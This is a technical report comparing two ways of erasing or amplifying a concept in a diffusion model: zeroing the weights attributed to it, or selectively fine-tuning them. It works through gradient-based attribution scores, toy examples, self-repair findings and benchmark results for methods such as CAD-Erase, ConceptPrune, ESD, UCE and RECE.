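# Fine-tuning or zeroing: how to erase or strengthen a concept through the model components attributed to it

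## The question and the terms it uses

Concept erasure means editing a trained generative model so that it stops producing a particular thing, such as a kind of object, an artist's style, nudity or, in a language model, a body of dangerous knowledge. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most methods start from a trained model because retraining a large image model from scratch is costly. The same tools can also strengthen a concept that the model renders poorly. Many of these methods score the parts of the network by how much each contributes to the concept and then change only the highest-scoring parts, though there is less agreement on how to change them.

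Suppose the people who run an image generator want it to stop drawing English springers, a breed of spaniel, and have found the small share of its weights, perhaps one in a thousand, that matters most for the breed. They can set those weights to zero, or they can train only those weights in small steps until the springers are gone. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, tried zeroing on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model. An image classifier recognised the breed in 93.8% of the 500 pictures of springers generated before the edit and in 1.4% of those generated after it. Zeroing is quick and needs no training. Training takes more computation, but it can stop halfway, move a weight in either direction, and include a penalty for damage to other concepts, such as churches and golf balls. The question is which edit erases more and harms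 the rest of the model less, and whether any advantage of training justifies the extra computation.

### Parameters, gradients and fine-tuning steps

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers by which a neural network multiplies its inputs to produce an output. Training sets these numbers. The text-to-image model in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) has 1.45 billion of them, and Stable Diffusion is based on its design.

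To train a network, one first chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For erasure, the loss might be high whenever the prompt "English springer" still leads to a springer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. A fine-tuning step then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

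w ← w − η·g

Here w is the parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.40, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, one step changes the weight to 0.38. Each step moves all the weights, which changes all the gradients, so the program recomputes them before taking another step. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing erasure methods often need hundreds or thousands of steps. Zeroing would change the same weight from 0.40 to 0 at once, without recomputing the gradient.

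### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ·x₀ + √(1 − aₜ)·ε

The number aₜ shrinks as the time step t grows, so almost nothing but noise remains at late time steps. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting a portion of the noise that the network predicts. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) used 50 rounds of subtraction in *ConceptPrune*. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation required by running the process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. In their text-to-image model, the latent is a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid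 into a picture.

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. It contains residual blocks, which process the image by convolution and take in the time step, and transformer blocks, which take in the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes this arrangement in detail for the first Stable Diffusion. Each transformer block contains self-attention layers, which relate the points of the image to one another, and two other kinds of layer that are important in the rest of this report.

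A cross-attention layer brings information from the prompt into the image. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Each point of the image supplies a query, Q, and each piece of text supplies a key, K, and a value, V. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the match scores between queries and keys into positive weights that add up to one. Each image point therefore receives a weighted average of the text values, with the most weight on the text whose key best matches its query. A feed-forward layer processes each image point separately and doesn't use the text. It multiplies the point's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 feed-forward layers.

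Researchers disagree on whether to edit the feed-forward layers or cross-attention. Chavhan and colleagues zero weights in the feed-forward layers, as do Nguyen and colleagues in their main experiments on objects. Mansi and colleagues train cross-attention weights because they think concepts reside mainly there.

### Components, scores and edits

A component is any part of a network that one can edit separately. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, give convolution filters, attention heads and single parameters as examples, and let the investigator choose the level of detail. Nguyen and colleagues work with single parameters. In this literature, "neuron" usually means one output of a layer, which depends on a row of parameters, but Chavhan and colleagues prune "weight neurons", each of which is a single entry in a matrix.

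An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to a concept. To compute it, Shah and colleagues zero a random subset of components, record the model's output, and repeat this between 50,000 and 200,000 times, depending on the model. They then fit a linear regression in which each component's coefficient is its score. This is too slow for a diffusion model, where every trial requires generating images, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the regression with a gradient-based approximation. In both methods, removing a component with a positive score (a positive component) weakens the concept, and removing one with a negative score (a negative component) strengthens it. Both methods also assume that the effects of separate components add up. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is false of real networks, but they find that the resulting predictions are still accurate.

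Zeroing sets a component to zero. Papers also call it ablation, knockout, pruning or masking. Shah and colleagues warn against thinking of it as taking a part out, because the later layers still run and now receive kinds of inputs they did not receive in training. Scaling multiplies a component by a fixed factor. Neither method involves further training.

Selective fine-tuning applies the step described above to a chosen set of parameters and freezes the others. The update is w ← w − η·m·g, where m is 1 for a chosen parameter and 0 for the rest. These ones and zeros form the saliency mask. In SalUn, an earlier method that Mansi and colleagues describe, a parameter enters the mask if the absolute size of its gradient, summed over examples, exceeds a threshold. Absolute size has no sign, so this mask, unlike an attribution score, does not separate positive from negative components. In work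 on language models, the same idea is called localized unlearning, as in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Selective fine-tuning often adds a preservation loss, a term that penalises changes in the model's behaviour on other concepts. Zeroing has no natural place for such a term, so its only protection against side effects (damage to other concepts or to general quality) is the choice of components.

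Some studies edit features instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers that flow between its layers) as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a single concept. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja trained a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model's activations, without labels, and used its features to remove concepts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) combines feature editing with fine-tuning. It multiplies the concept's features by a negative factor, then trains the model's own weights to reproduce the altered output.

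There are four basic edits: lowering or raising positive components, and lowering or raising negative ones. Here, lowering a component means shrinking its influence toward zero, whatever the sign of the weight.

| Aim | Edit to positive components | Edit to negative components |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the concept | Lower them: zero, scale down or train down | Raise them: scale up or train up |
| Strengthen the concept | Raise them: scale up or train up | Lower them: zero, scale down or train down |

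Zeroing can only weaken a component, so it covers just two of the four cells. Nguyen and colleagues tried both, and also a third, erasing objects by scaling up the negative components. The remaining cell, strengthening a concept by scaling up its positive components, has a precedent in language models, where Dai and colleagues raised the activations of neurons they had tied to particular facts. Fine-tuning can cover any cell, or several at once, because it moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss.

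### Where the question comes from

Nguyen, Phan and Doan first posted their paper in December 2024, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. They aimed to explain how the parts of a diffusion model work together, and used the two editing algorithms mainly to test that explanation. They write that better algorithms than zeroing the top-scoring parameters may exist, and that, for example, "one can finetune these positive or negative components" to erase or amplify concepts more effectively. They leave this to future work and repeat the suggestion in an appendix on limitations, but report no experiments that test it.

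Methods for both kinds of edit existed by then. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes SalUn, which updates only the parameters most associated with a concept, and ConceptPrune, which prunes such parameters. But the two methods use different scores to pick their parameters and pick them from different layers, so if one does better, the reason could be either the edit or the selection. A cleaner test applies both edits to the same components and scores them on the same prompts. It also needs a location control, which repeats each edit on random or differently chosen components, because training other parts of the network might erase the concept just as well.

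### How studies measure the result

Mansi and colleagues say an edit should suppress the concept, leave other images unaffected, and use little computation and data. Computation and data use is simple to report, in training steps, seconds or memory. For the other two criteria, researchers rely on automatic measures, several of which mean different things in different papers.

Classifier accuracy is the usual measure for objects. A pretrained classifier, often ResNet-50, labels the generated images, and the study reports how often the label matches the prompt. After erasure, accuracy should be low for the target class and stay high for other classes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the concept, so a lower rate is better, despite the name.

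To measure nudity, studies count the exposed body parts that a program, usually NudeNet, detects in images generated from a fixed list of risky prompts. Nguyen and colleagues count nine kinds of body part, including armpits and feet, whereas *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) considers four and warns that NudeNet has biases and raises false alarms. Totals from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

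FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how different two sets of images are, with lower scores meaning more similar sets. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets' features: ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). The second set usually consists of real photographs, but *TRCE* (2025) uses images from the unedited model, so its FID measures how much the edit changed the output rather than how realistic the output is.

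The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, turns the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. After a concept is erased, the score should be low on prompts for that concept and high on ordinary prompts.

Attack success rate tests whether erasure holds against an adversary. In *EGLOCE* (2026), it is the fraction of adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring the concept back, that still produce it. Some attacks use ready-made lists of prompts, and others optimise new prompts against the edited model, which is a harder test. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses the same name for a measure that involves no attack. It compares how often a detector or classifier finds the concept after erasure with how often it did before, so a low rate on this measure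 is not evidence of robustness. A recovery test is an attempt to bring back an erased concept, and it can use adversarial prompts or further training. *Erased but Recoverable* calls a model's resistance to further training "erasure persistence".

For language models, studies report a forget score on the material to be erased and a retain score on the material to be kept. The material to be erased differs between benchmarks, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes. TOFU uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, MUSE uses books and news articles, and WMDP uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For WMDP, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) takes accuracy on those questions as the forget score and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, as the retain score. The forget score should fall toward the level of guessing while the retain score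 stays the same. The retain score is needed to detect a model that has lost the ability to answer any question, because its forget score would also be at the level of guessing.

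## What the arithmetic predicts for zeroing and for fine-tuning

An attribution score estimates an edit's effect before anyone makes the edit, while classifier accuracy, FID and the other measures are computed afterward. The score that Nguyen, Phan and Doan use estimates the effect of zeroing, so the weights it ranks highest may not be the best ones to fine-tune.

### From masked runs to a single gradient

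Shah and colleagues describe any choice of components to zero by a list of ones and zeros, in which kᵢ is 1 if component i stays and 0 if it goes. They then approximate the model's output on one example by a linear formula:

f(k) ≈ b + α₁k₁ + α₂k₂ + … + α_d·k_d

Here d is the number of components, b is a constant and αᵢ is the attribution score of component i. For an image classifier, f is the margin between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. Under this formula, zeroing component i lowers the output by αᵢ, no matter which other components are already zeroed.

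In COAR (component attribution via regression), each masked run gives one equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns. An ordinary regression therefore needs more runs than there are components, and extra runs help to average out the interactions that the formula ignores. They used from 50,000 runs, for a classifier with 2,306 components, to 200,000, for a classifier with 82,944 components and for the language model GPT-2, which they divided into 64,512. They found that two to five times fewer runs would lower accuracy only slightly. Even so, a diffusion model split into single parameters has hundreds of millions of components, far too many for this approach.

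To derive their gradient-based shortcut, Nguyen and colleagues start with a number, J(c, w), that is high when a model with parameters w generates the concept c well. Its gradient is gᵢ = ∂J/∂wᵢ. Zeroing a set S of parameters changes w to w̃. According to the linear formula, J then falls by the sum of the scores in S. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats J as a straight line with the slope it has at the current weights, gives another expression for the same fall:

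J(c, w) − J(c, w̃) ≈ Σ (wᵢ − 0)·gᵢ = Σ wᵢ·gᵢ, summed over the parameters in S

Matching the two expressions term by term gives αᵢ ≈ wᵢ·gᵢ. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute this product for every parameter.

Engineers have used related scores for pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a network to make it smaller. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that a first-order estimate agrees well with the true importance of neurons. But concept erasure removes the parts with the highest scores, whereas pruning removes those with the lowest, where even a large relative error does little harm.

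Nguyen and colleagues checked the shortcut on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by zeroing a small random share of the parameters and comparing the actual change in J with the sum of the scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and describe the Pearson correlation as "good", but give no figure. This check is also easier than predicting the effect of the actual edit, because a random set consists mostly of weights with small scores, whereas the edit zeroes those with the most extreme scores. Picking the largest of millions of estimates also favours those that happen to be too high.

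The first version of the COAR paper contains a harder test of the same product, which Shah and colleagues call gradient-times-parameter and use as a baseline. They zeroed random sets of components in three image classifiers and correlated the predicted outputs with the real ones. They also tested scores obtained by zeroing each component alone.

| Classifier | Share of components zeroed | Gradient times parameter | Zeroing each component alone | COAR regression |
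|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The middle column of correlations uses the measured effect of zeroing each component alone, without a Taylor expansion, so its gap from 1 comes from adding up separate effects. The further drop to the gradient column comes from the straight-line estimate. Both errors grow with the size of the edit. When Shah and colleagues zeroed 10% of the ResNet-50 instead of 5%, the gradient-based correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Their components were whole filters or rows of weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues zero single parameters, and only about 0.1% of them. The estimate should therefore be better in the diffusion model, but how much better is unknown without the missing correlation.

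### Two objectives and two rankings

The scores also depend on the choice of J, and Nguyen and colleagues use one objective to erase and another to amplify. For erasure they generate images of the concept, add noise, and compare two predictions of that noise:

J_erase = average of ‖Φ(xₜ, c₀, t) − Φ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

Φ is the network's prediction, c is the target prompt, such as "parachute", and c₀ is a base prompt, such as an empty one. J_erase is zero when "parachute" makes no difference to the prediction. The program treats the first prediction as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the score estimates only how a weight acts through the second prediction, although zeroing the weight changes both.

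For amplification they take five real photographs of the object and use the ordinary training loss with a minus sign:

J_amplify = −average of ‖ε − Φ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

This number rises as the network gets better at removing noise from the photographs. To erase, they zero the weights with the highest scores under J_erase, and to amplify, they zero those with the lowest scores under J_amplify. The two sets come from different rankings, so the same weight could have a positive score under both objectives, or a negative score under both. A single edit that trains the positive components down and the negative ones up would need both sets computed from one objective, because otherwise its two halves could work against each other.

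### The two edits favour different weights

Zeroing a weight changes it by its full value, w, so the predicted fall in J is w·g. A gradient step that lowers J changes the weight by η·g, so the predicted fall is η·g². Only the prediction for zeroing depends on the size of the weight.

Zeroing a small weight with a large gradient is predicted to have little effect, even though fine-tuning it can have a large one. For weights w = (2, 0.01) with gradients g = (0.3, 5), zeroing the first is predicted to lower J by 0.6 and zeroing the second by 0.05, so an editor who can zero only one should choose the first. With η = 0.1, a gradient step on the first weight is predicted to lower J by only 0.009, and a step on the second by 2.5. The step on the second weight moves it well past zero, from 0.01 to −0.49.

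If the score w·g is negative, zeroing the weight raises J. A gradient step still lowers J, by moving the weight away from zero, because the predicted fall is η·g², which is never negative. Training only the components with positive scores, an option Nguyen and colleagues mention, therefore excludes weights that training could use. A saliency mask that selects the weights with the largest gradients better matches the effect of a gradient step. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient, so their first step moves every weight by about η and the predicted fall is η·|g|, which still ranks weights by the size of the gradient.

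A score designed for choosing which weights to train can nevertheless contain the zeroing score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, imagine multiplying one weight of a language model by 1 + μ and letting the model readjust so that it still performs well on the data to be kept. They then ask how much the forget loss, which training lowers in order to erase, would change. For small μ, their answer is proportional to

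wᵢ·gᵢ − (1/γ)·rᵢ·gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the forget loss, rᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the data to be kept, and γ is a constant used in place of that second loss's curvature. The first term is the zeroing score. The second accounts for side effects, which w·g ignores, and its weight depends heavily on γ. Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for the TOFU and WMDP benchmarks, which multiplies the second term by a million. For erasing the Harry Potter books and toxic language, they set it to 10⁴ and 10⁶, which leaves almost only w·g. In those two tasks they choose which weights to train by what is in effect a zeroing score, which doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on those weights lower the loss fastest.

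### What training can reach

There is a simple argument that fine-tuning should do at least as well as zeroing. Suppose that both edits may change the same set of weights, S, and that L is the loss one wants to minimise. Zeroing gives S a single setting, all zeros. Training can in principle give S any setting, and all zeros is one of them. So

lowest L over all settings of S ≤ L with S set to zero

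This holds for any loss, including one that contains a preservation loss. It supports Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning the same components might work better.

The inequality concerns the best setting of S, though, and an optimiser may not find it. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and follows the local slope for a limited number of steps, so it can stop at a higher loss than the zeroed model's. Training from the zeroed model instead, and keeping the trained model only if its loss is lower, ensures that the result is no worse than zeroing on that loss, measured on the same data.

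A lower loss may not mean that less of the concept appears in the pictures. J_erase compares predictions at single time steps, while a user sees the result of about 50 denoising steps. Zeroing uses J_erase once, to rank the weights. Fine-tuning reduces it over many training steps, and can do so by changing the response to the training prompts while other wordings still produce the concept. The comparison therefore needs measures that neither edit optimised, such as a classifier's accuracy on pictures generated from new prompts. Fine-tuning may also be easier to undo than zeroing, because it can reach a low loss with a small change to the weights.

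### Two weights shared by two concepts

The argument covers side effects only if the loss includes them. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. The target concept has strength T = 3a + b, and another concept, which should stay unchanged, has strength O = a + 4b. Before any edit, T = 4 and O = 5. The zeroing scores for T are 3 for a and 1 for b, so an editor who zeroes one weight picks a.

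| Edit | a | b | T (aim: 0) | O (aim: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Zero a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Train a alone until T = 0 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Train a alone on T² + (O − 5)² | −0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Train both on T² alone | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Train both until T = 0, holding O at 5 | −0.45 | 1.36 | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing a leaves a quarter of the target, T, and lowers the other concept, O, by one point. Training a alone removes the target completely, because a can go below zero, but lowers O further, to 3.67. Adding a preservation loss helps only a little when only a can change, because no single value of a both removes the target and preserves the other concept. Training then ends at T = 0.4 and O = 3.8.

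Freeing the second weight gives a worse result if the loss includes only T. Gradient descent then moves a and b in the ratio 3 to 1, the quickest way to lower T, and O falls to 2.2, the lowest value in the table. With both weights free and O held at 5, training removes the target without weakening the other concept. It lowers a to −5/11 and raises b to 15/11 to compensate. Zeroing cannot do this, because it never raises a weight. The advantage of training thus depends on having both enough free weights and a preservation loss to constrain how they change. In this example, a preservation loss gains little without enough free weights, and freeing more weights without a preservation loss does harm.

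Preservation would still fail if the other concept were O = 6a + 2b, exactly twice T, because no setting of a and b could remove one and keep the other. Real concepts can come close to this. Nguyen and colleagues found that erasing the style of Rembrandt can also alter that of Caravaggio, whose paintings look similar. A preservation loss also protects only the concepts it covers. If it omits a third concept, P = a + b, which starts at 2, zeroing a lowers P to 1, and the apparently perfect edit in the last row lowers it to 0.91.

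### Curvature and interactions

In this toy model T and O are linear, so the gradient predicts every change in them exactly. Real objectives curve. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the estimate with one more term. When a weight w goes to zero, the loss changes by approximately

−w·g + (w²/2)·h

where h is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If J = w² and w = 2, then g = 4 and h = 2. The first-order score predicts a fall of 8, which is impossible, since J is only 4 and cannot be negative. The second term adds back 4 and gives the right answer. J_erase is also a squared distance, so similar overestimates are likely there.

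The extra term relies on assumptions of its own. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, lists the usual ones: the model is well trained, so the gradient of its loss is negligible, the change is small, and the curvature stays constant along the way. The first is a problem for J_amplify, the training loss with its sign reversed. Near the end of training, that loss has little slope on average, though it may have more on five particular photographs. Where the slope is small, a score based on slope alone misses most of the effect. Zeroing also makes the second assumption hard to meet. Jia and colleagues point out that their expansion needs μ to be small, and zeroing a weight corresponds to μ = −1.

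Gradient steps that are too long go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, the step on the second weight had length 0.5 and a predicted gain of 2.5. If h were 20, the curvature term would be (0.5²/2)·20 = 2.5, which would cancel the gain. With η = 0.01, the step shrinks to 0.05 and the gain is 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225. Training recomputes the gradient after each step, so each estimate has to be accurate only over that step, whereas the zeroing score has to be accurate all the way from w to 0.

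Components also interact. In the second-order estimate, zeroing weights i and j together adds a term wᵢ·wⱼ·Hᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is how fast the slope for one weight changes as the other weight changes. A thousand weights form 499,500 such pairs, and w·g includes none of these terms. If J = a·b and both weights are 1, each has a score of 1, so the predicted fall in J from zeroing both is 2. The real fall is 1, because zeroing either weight alone brings J to zero. Interactions can also hide a component's importance. If J is the larger of a and b, with a = 1 and b = 0.9, then a has a score of 1 and b has a score of 0. But zeroing a lowers J by only 0.1, because J then equals b.

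### When other parts compensate

Researchers have found similar behaviour in language models and call it self-repair. In the best-studied case, GPT-2 Small is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

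Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of the intact model: its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The score w·g is also measured on the intact model, so it can miss such a backup too. They tested how well different scores pick out the eight backups from 141 candidate heads, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing each head alone scored 0.603. Attribution patching, a gradient method that Shah and colleagues compare to gradient-times-parameter, scored 0.650. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grows once the three main heads are removed scored 0.941. This ranking scored only about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups are specific to the three main heads.

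Compensation also occurs outside this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. After they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more. The model had trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and might have been expected to teach such redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the drop in score predicted from a head's direct contribution minus the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3. They found that the repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's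 direct contribution.

Part of the self-repair comes from normalisation. These models repeatedly divide their internal vectors by a measure of the vectors' size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the division enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this. They examined one head closely, on the words where it contributed most. Zeroing the head caused the enlargement every time, while substituting its output from other text caused it about 91% of the time. Stable Diffusion's U-Net also has normalisation layers, so the same thing could happen there.

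Zeroing positive components can also weaken the negative ones, so that the concept loses less than the scores predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to produce. Once the three copying heads are removed, the model predicts that name less strongly, and the two heads suppress it less.

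Whether w·g already allows for this depends on how the compensation works. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that removing a component does not switch on a separate compensation mechanism. In each of four language models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict, and gradually varied the signal in those neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons even in the untouched model. The response was close to linear. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation at other strengths, depending on the model. Outside the natural range of the signal, the response levelled off.

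A gradient includes the response of every later layer to a small change. If later layers compensate linearly, w·g already counts that compensation, and errors arise mainly when zeroing pushes the signal out of its natural range. But the gradient entirely misses backups that are dormant, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues. Each case may hold for some heads. In the Mary and John task, Ahmad and colleagues found linear compensation for seven of the ten heads they could test. Their main evidence comes from a single task. None of these studies examined a diffusion model, and they removed heads, layers or neurons rather than scattered individual weights, so we can only guess the size of the effect in an image generator.

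If it does occur there, it favours training, because each new gradient reflects how the rest of the network has responded. Zeroing a few weights at a time and recomputing the scores after each round could give some of the same benefit. A backup outside the chosen set is harder for both edits to counter. Zeroing leaves it running, and training can cancel it only by pushing the chosen weights further, as it pushed a to −0.33 in the toy model, with the same risk to other concepts.

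## Experiments that erase a concept by zeroing components

The score w·g only roughly predicts the effect of zeroing a weight, but choosing weights by this score is enough to remove most objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues' erasure procedure, CAD-Erase (CAD stands for component attribution for diffusion models), scores every weight by w·g under J_erase. It then zeroes the highest-scoring weights in each row of each weight matrix, up to a fixed percentage of the row.

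The percentage applies to each row separately, so the zeroed weights are not simply the highest-scoring ones in the model. Zeroing can remove the top weights from a row that matters little for the concept and still leave all but a few weights in a row that matters a great deal.

### Ten kinds of object

The main experiment used ten classes from ImageNette, a small set of photographs of easily recognised things such as churches, chain saws and golf balls. For each class, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed 0.1% of the components, generated 500 images per class and had a ResNet-50 label them. Average accuracy on the target class fell from 78.18% to 1.82%. The highest accuracy on any target after its edit was 4.4%, for French horns. Cassette players add little to this evidence, because the original model drew a recognisable one only 7.2% of the time.

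Accuracy on the nine classes that should have stayed the same fell from 78.18% to 71.19%. The drop varied widely with the class erased, and was about 3 points for golf balls and almost 14 for garbage trucks. Zeroing a larger share of the weights lowers accuracy on the other classes further, but most of that extra drop comes after accuracy on the target class has already fallen to nearly zero.

The same experiment included four other methods. ESD fine-tunes the U-Net. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes it, a frozen copy of the original model, Φ*, supplies the prediction that the edited model learns to give for the target prompt c:

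Φ*(xₜ, c₀, t) − s·[Φ*(xₜ, c, t) − Φ*(xₜ, c₀, t)]

The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the predicted noise. ESD trains the model to make the opposite change, s times as large. Its loss has no term for other concepts.

UCE and RECE are closed-form edits, which compute new weights from a formula instead of approaching them in steps. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that such methods change the matrices in cross-attention that turn text into keys and values. Let c now be the vector for the unwanted text, W₀ the original matrix and v* the output one would prefer, such as the output for a different word. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced UCE, gives a simple case that for one concept reduces to

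W = (v*cᵀ + λW₀)(ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how firmly W stays near its old values. If c has length 1, the new output for c is (v* + λW₀c)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the output moves 91% of the way to v*. The output for any text vector at right angles to c does not change at all. Real text vectors overlap, so UCE adds a list of concepts whose outputs should stay where they were. RECE starts from a model that UCE has edited, computes text vectors that can still bring the concept back, and erases those too, as *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes.

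ConceptPrune also zeroes weights, but Chavhan and colleagues choose them without gradients. They score each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, first on prompts with the concept ("a cat in Van Gogh style") and then on matching prompts without it ("a cat"). A weight qualifies if its score with the concept is among the highest in its row and is higher than its score without the concept. They usually do this at each of the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and zero every weight that qualifies at any of those steps. Like SalUn's mask, this score does not separate positive from negative components.

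| Method | Kind of edit | Accuracy on target class | Accuracy on other classes | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.18% | 78.18% | – |
| CAD-Erase | Zeroing | 1.82% | 71.19% | 66 |
| ConceptPrune | Zeroing | 13.26% | 66.01% | 230 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 0.68% | 51.15% | 5,691 |
| UCE | Closed form | 3.25% | 78.91% | 9 |
| RECE | Closed form | 0.12% | 77.76% | 26 |

On these averages, RECE erases more than CAD-Erase and does almost no damage to the other classes, although Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD-Erase as on par with UCE and RECE. UCE also leaves the other classes intact, and its higher average on the targets comes from only two of them, churches and garbage trucks, which the classifier still recognised about 15% of the time. RECE's figures are the same as UCE's for the five classes where UCE had already reached zero, so only the other five can be used to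 test what RECE adds.

CAD-Erase took 66 seconds to erase either an object or an art style. ESD took an hour and a half, about 86 times as long. The closed-form edits, UCE and RECE, were faster than CAD-Erase for objects but slower for art styles, where they must also preserve many unrelated artists. UCE took 386 seconds for art styles and RECE took 470.

The 27-point drop on the other classes under ESD is only weak evidence for zeroing over fine-tuning, because it may depend on which version of ESD was used. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains other parts of the U-Net. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-x preserves other concepts well while ESD-u can damage them badly. Nguyen and colleagues write only that they fine-tune the U-Net, so the drop may come from training many weights without a preservation loss.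 We can infer little from it about fine-tuning only the small set of weights that CAD-Erase zeroes.

Results for the same method also differ between papers. Chavhan and colleagues report 1.8% on the target and 80.4% on other classes for ConceptPrune, far better than the 13.26% and 66.01% in the table. Their figures for ESD are 12.5% and 66.9%, so it erased less and did less damage in their tests. Only the UCE results are nearly the same in both papers, with Chavhan and colleagues reporting 2.7% and 80.2%. Nguyen and colleagues ran ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5 and had to choose one threshold themselves because the original paper does not give it. Each team's own method beats the other's zeroing or fine-tuning baselines on at least one measure, and small gaps in such tables deserve little weight.

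ConceptPrune's experiments show that zeroing the weights for one concept can also affect others that share those weights. Erasing English springers also removed a few related breeds of dog. In another test, Chavhan and colleagues zeroed weights tied to men to make the model draw women, or the reverse. This worked 87% of the time across 35 professions, but in some of the failures the person vanished from the picture.

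### Nudity and art styles

To erase nudity, Nguyen and colleagues scored the components using the prompt "naked" and zeroed 0.075% of them. They then generated images from 4,702 risky prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. They also measured CLIP score and FID on 30,000 ordinary captions. The second column of counts below leaves out armpits, bellies, feet and male breasts.

| Method | All body parts | Buttocks, female breasts and genitals | CLIP score | FID |
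|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 798 | 344 | 31.32 | 14.13 |
| CAD-Erase | 43 | 28 | 31.30 | 12.44 |
| ConceptPrune | 62 | 23 | 31.16 | 15.26 |
| ESD | 88 | 51 | 30.27 | 14.50 |
| RECE | 98 | 34 | 30.94 | 14.63 |
| UCE | 229 | 85 | 31.25 | 14.56 |

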